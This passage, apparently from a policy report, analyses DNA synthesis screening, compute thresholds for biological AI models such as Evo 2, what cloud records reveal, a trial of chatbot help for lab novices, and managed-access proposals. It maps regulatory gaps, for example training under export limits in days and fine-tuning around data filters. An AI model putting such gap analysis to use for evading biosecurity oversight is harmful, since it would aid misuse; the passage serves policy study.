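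Secrecy is also a concern because a sequence can reveal a drug that a company has not yet announced or patented. A system for detecting split orders would combine information from competing suppliers, so a leak could expose many customers at once. The bill requires a "privacy-preserving" way to submit this information but does not specify the technical method. It also exempts customer information from public-records requests. A secure enclave of the kind OpenMined tested for AI models could in principle compare orders and release only a warning. If a warning looked serious, investigators would still have to see the sequence and the customer's name.

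Foreign competition is harder to deal with. ChinaTalk warns that customers would turn to suppliers in countries with weaker rules, and says China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers. That figure counts companies, so it doesn't show how much of the world's DNA they make. Hopkins expects many foreign companies to screen because they would have to meet US rules to sell in the American market. This is plausible for suppliers with a lot of American business, but much less so for those that sell mainly in Asia. A US court would also have trouble collecting $750,000 from a company with no assets in the United States.

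State laws have the same problem on a smaller scale. Gammack supports federal legislation partly because he thinks a California bill, AB 1864, would add to a patchwork of rules that customers could easily avoid by ordering from elsewhere.

ChinaTalk proposes adding DNA screening to the AI talks between Washington and Beijing, arguing that neither side has a strong reason to oppose it and that compliance would be relatively easy to verify. Test orders support the second claim, because a tester can order DNA from a Chinese supplier by post, while an American official needs permission to count chips in a Chinese data center. The two governments would have to agree on the tests in advance so that neither mistook one for an attempt to obtain a weapon.

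## Biological AI models: what computing records can reveal

A DNA supplier sees a dangerous design only after someone has produced it. In October 2023 the US government tried to get an earlier warning by tracking the training of models that might help produce such designs. President Biden's executive order on AI required companies to report any model trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³ FLOP. The threshold for other models was 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousand times higher. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone could learn much from it. Its lower threshold still raises the question of how much the amount of computing used to train a model reveals about its biological risk.

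### Why biology had a lower threshold

A biological AI model learns from DNA, RNA or protein sequences much as a language model learns from text. Depending on the model, it can predict a protein's shape, estimate the effect of a mutation or write new sequences. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* describes the worry behind the executive order, which was that someone could use such tools to design new pathogens or toxins, or to change a sequence just enough to escape screening.

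The order does not explain the figure of 10²³, but the most likely reason is that biological models are small, so a single threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed them all. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* identified one model, the Chinese xTrimoPGLM-100B, at six times the lower threshold, and more than a dozen others within a factor of ten of it. Biological models are also trained entirely on biology, unlike language models, which are trained mostly on other subjects.

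According to the order's text in the Federal Register (2023), a company whose model exceeded the threshold had to tell the government about its current and planned training, its protection of the model's parameters, and its safety tests, including tests of whether the model made biological weapons easier to develop. The government relied on the developer to report itself. The order's separate reporting duty for American cloud companies covered only models that could help with cyberattacks, with a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A foreign customer could therefore have trained a biological model with 10²⁴ FLOP on an American cloud without triggering a report.

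The wording left other gaps. The reporting duty applied to "companies", although universities produce most published biological models. It also applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. Epoch AI pointed out that a general model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could have every known protein sequence in its training data and still fall outside both thresholds, because most of that data would be ordinary text.

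No federal law has replaced the reporting duty. A 2026 Congressional Research Service report noted that Congress had passed no law creating broad powers over AI, according to Legis1. The European Union also uses 10²³ FLOP in its test for a "general-purpose" model, but the model must also generate language, or make images or video from text. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law for Now* notes that this seems to exclude biological models that meet the computing threshold. The EU's AI Office could close part of the gap by deciding that some of these models already meet the language requirement.

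### Estimating the compute behind Evo 2

Evo 2 is a model that analyzes and generates DNA sequences. The Arc Institute, a California non-profit, developed it with Nvidia and other partners. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the larger version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each of which is one nucleotide. An outsider can use these two numbers to estimate how much computing the training required.

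A common rule of thumb for training is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 counts two operations per parameter and token for running the data through the model, and twice as many for working out the parameters' contributions to the error. For Evo 2 this gives

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or about 22 times the threshold. The rule leaves out some operations that become more important with very long sequences, which Evo 2 can handle, so the true figure may be higher.

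The smaller version of Evo 2 has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives 1.01 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 1% above the threshold. This rule of thumb is too rough to show whether the model crossed the threshold, so a regulator would need the developer's own logs.

If a developer publishes neither number, an investigator can estimate the compute from the number of chips and the training time. NVIDIA's *Understanding the Language of Life's Biomolecules Across Evolution at a New Scale* says the largest model used 2,048 H100s, and Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* says training took "several months". At 40% of their peak speed, those chips would have needed about a month. If "several" means three, they averaged about 14% of their peak, or spent much of the time on tests, restarts and other versions. An investigator who assumed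 40% for all three months would have overestimated the compute about threefold. Such an estimate is accurate enough to tell a model of 10²⁴ FLOP from one of 10²², but not to enforce an exact limit.

### Four days on 750 chips

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers at its peak. A cluster of 750 running at 40% of that speed performs

750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

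and reaches the biological threshold in

10²³ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 333,000 seconds, or 3.9 days

| Training run | FLOP | Time on 750 H100s at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, smaller version | 1.0 × 10²³ | 4 days |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10²³ | 23 days |
| Evo 2, larger version | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 86 days |
| The order's threshold for other models | 10²⁶ | 10½ years |

These 750 chips are just below the limit in the US rule on rented computing. A Chinese company could therefore rent them abroad without its supplier needing a licence under that limit, and train a model at the old biological threshold in less than a week. The limit barely hinders the training of a biological model, although it seriously slows the training of a leading general-purpose one.

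The assumed 40% utilization may be optimistic. xTrimoPGLM-100B's developers used 768 of Nvidia's older A100s for over five months, which works out to about 18% of the chips' peak performance. At 15%, the 750 H100s would need ten days instead of four, which hardly changes the conclusion.

The 2023 order also required owners to report clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, but that would not have helped. At 40% of its peak speed, a cluster that size would pass 10²³ FLOP in 42 minutes.

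### Why size is a poor guide to danger

The four-day figure measures how quickly someone could train a model of a certain size, not whether the model would be good or dangerous. The developer would still need suitable data and people who know how to use it. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a review of 1,196 models, concludes that progress in biological AI depends more on the quality and supply of data than on computing power. Epoch suspects that computing power matters even less for abilities that someone could misuse.

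Evo 2 is one of the largest biological models, but its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. When Brixi and colleagues tested it on proteins from human viruses, its predictions had no correlation with how well the proteins worked, and the ones it generated were essentially random. A much smaller model trained to predict how easily a virus spreads could be a greater concern, even if its training used far less than 10²³ FLOP. Specialised models also tend to be smaller. According to Epoch AI, the largest specialised protein models, such as AlphaFold, use about a tenth as much training compute as the largest protein language models.

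A threshold could still help in choosing which developers to question first, but it is a bad way to decide which models are safe to ignore.

### What a cloud company could see

Suppose a start-up rents 750 H100s for four days. The cloud company's records will show who paid, when the customer logged in, from which network addresses, and how much computing it used (72,000 chip-hours). The 2023 order would have made foreign resellers of American cloud services keep similar records on foreign customers, including names, postal addresses, payment details and access times.

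These records are good at ruling out large training runs. Even at the H100's top speed on 8-bit numbers, about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, training a model with 10²³ FLOP takes nearly 14,000 chip-hours. A customer that used only 5,000 cannot have done all of that training with one provider, though it could have done the rest with another. Higher usage doesn't identify the type of model, since a customer that used 72,000 chip-hours might have trained a biological model, a language model or a weather model.

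Power readings may show that the chips were training something, but probably not that the data were biological. Many biological models have the same basic design as language models, so the chips do much the same arithmetic on DNA as on English. To apply a special threshold for biology, the provider would have to see the software or the data. Sometimes it can, as when Arc trained Evo 2 on a managed Nvidia service with help from Nvidia's engineers, who knew what the model was. A customer that rents bare servers and runs its own software doesn't have to reveal nearly as much.

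Using a finished model leaves much less evidence in computing records than training one. Generating one nucleotide with Evo 2 takes about 2 × 40 billion operations, so a sequence of 10,000 takes 8 × 10¹⁴, which is less than a second's work for an H100 at peak speed. It takes longer in practice because the model writes one nucleotide at a time, but it would still add very little to a cloud bill. Training Evo 2 took as much computing as writing nearly three billion such sequences. Modifying an existing model can also be cheap. Paul Scharre's analysis for CNAS (2023) put the cost for general-purpose models at a few hundred dollars in many cases. Anyone can download Evo 2, so a user with suitable hardware doesn't need a cloud company at all.

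The provider also cannot see why the customer wants the results. Any experiments would take place in a laboratory, perhaps in another country, and would not appear in the computing records.

### Do chatbots help novices in the laboratory?

The danger also depends on whether people can use a computer's advice successfully in the laboratory. The best public evidence comes from a randomized trial of general-purpose chatbots, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

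The participants worked without instruction on tasks that model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind common in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest hindrance and a large benefit. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 tracked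 steps, which suggests that AI helped somewhat with getting started.

The participants' experience suggests that the AI models were of limited benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI group's confidence in the models fell over the eight weeks. The models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA task, and the novices were unlikely to notice these errors.

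The study by Hong and colleagues is decent evidence that the models of summer 2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in two months. It is weak evidence about the end of 2026, because the study began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 arrived only in its last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and did not test what a trained biologist could do with the same help.

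AI developers are more worried about the future. In the June 2026 letter in favour of compulsory DNA screening, signatories including several of their chief executives described a real possibility that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons would "meaningfully erode", as quoted by Ossoff. The forecast comes from companies with an interest in the rules they proposed, but they also have information that outsiders lack, because they test their models for dangerous biological abilities before release. Epoch AI lists GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 Pro among the models whose developers reported such tests. Knowing that a company ran a test reveals little about the result, and a good score on written questions may not predict success in the laboratory, as the trial showed. Jennifer Doudna, who won a Nobel Prize for her work on gene editing, was more sceptical, saying in a June 2026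 interview that chatbots were not yet coming up with new ideas, according to Legis1.

### Controlling the model, the data and the laboratory

Because computing records reveal little about purpose, several proposals would place checks closer to the biological work itself. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for NTI, sorts models into four levels of risk. Developers would openly release only the models at the lowest level. Users of the others would have to show that they are legitimate researchers, with stricter checks for riskier models.

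The checks could be lighter if the developer kept the model on its own servers and let users send it requests. The developer could then monitor use and keep its safeguards in place. Hosting also gives an investigator much better evidence than a cloud bill, because the host can see the sequence a user submitted and the one the model returned. Google DeepMind does something similar with AlphaFold 3. Anyone can use a hosted version, but only users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the parameters.

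Carter and Butchello also suggest that a developer could publish its code and data but withhold the trained parameters, if retraining would take too much computing for most people. This might stop an individual, but a company or government that could rent 750 H100s could reproduce a model at the old threshold in about four days and one like Evo 2 in about three months.

The main obstacle is that biologists usually share their work. In Epoch's review, 23% of models had openly available parameters and only 3.8% were available solely through a hosted service. Nobody can recall a model that others have already downloaded. Strict checks would also burden honest scientists, especially those without a well-known institution, and Carter and Butchello want criteria that such people can meet. Their framework is voluntary and unfinished. According to Yassif, in early 2026 NTI had yet to define its risk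 levels clearly or build a demonstration platform. CEPI, which funds vaccine development, plans tiered access to the data and models on its pandemic-preparedness platform.

Controls on training data would take effect earlier. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) discusses a proposal in *Science* for governing biological data, alongside NTI's framework. If data are the bottleneck, restricting the most sensitive data should do more than restricting chips. The US government has some leverage because it owns or helps to fund many of the largest databases. GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, already requires users to register with an institutional email address. But controls work best on unpublished data, and much of what a developer might want has been public for years.

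Developers can also filter the data themselves, as Evo 2's did. Brixi and colleagues acknowledge that further training on a specific task may get around this protection, and anyone can do that with an open model. Epoch found documented safeguards for only 3.2% of the models it reviewed. The figure was 95% for leading language models and 1.4% for the rest, so the companies that train with the most computing are also the most likely to have safeguards. A threshold based on compute alone would direct officials towards those companies and away from hundreds of small university models that nobody has assessed.

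Automated laboratories, which can run experiments with little human involvement, are another place to check. A customer could send one a design and receive the results without owning any equipment. The laboratory could ask who the customer is, as DNA suppliers do, and could refuse work that made no sense for that customer. It would see what the customer wanted to build and measure, which indicates purpose far better than chip-hours do. Carter and Butchello's framework covers software, and the US policy of November 2026 covers synthetic DNA and the machines that make it, so neither appears to cover a laboratory that runs experiments for remote customers.
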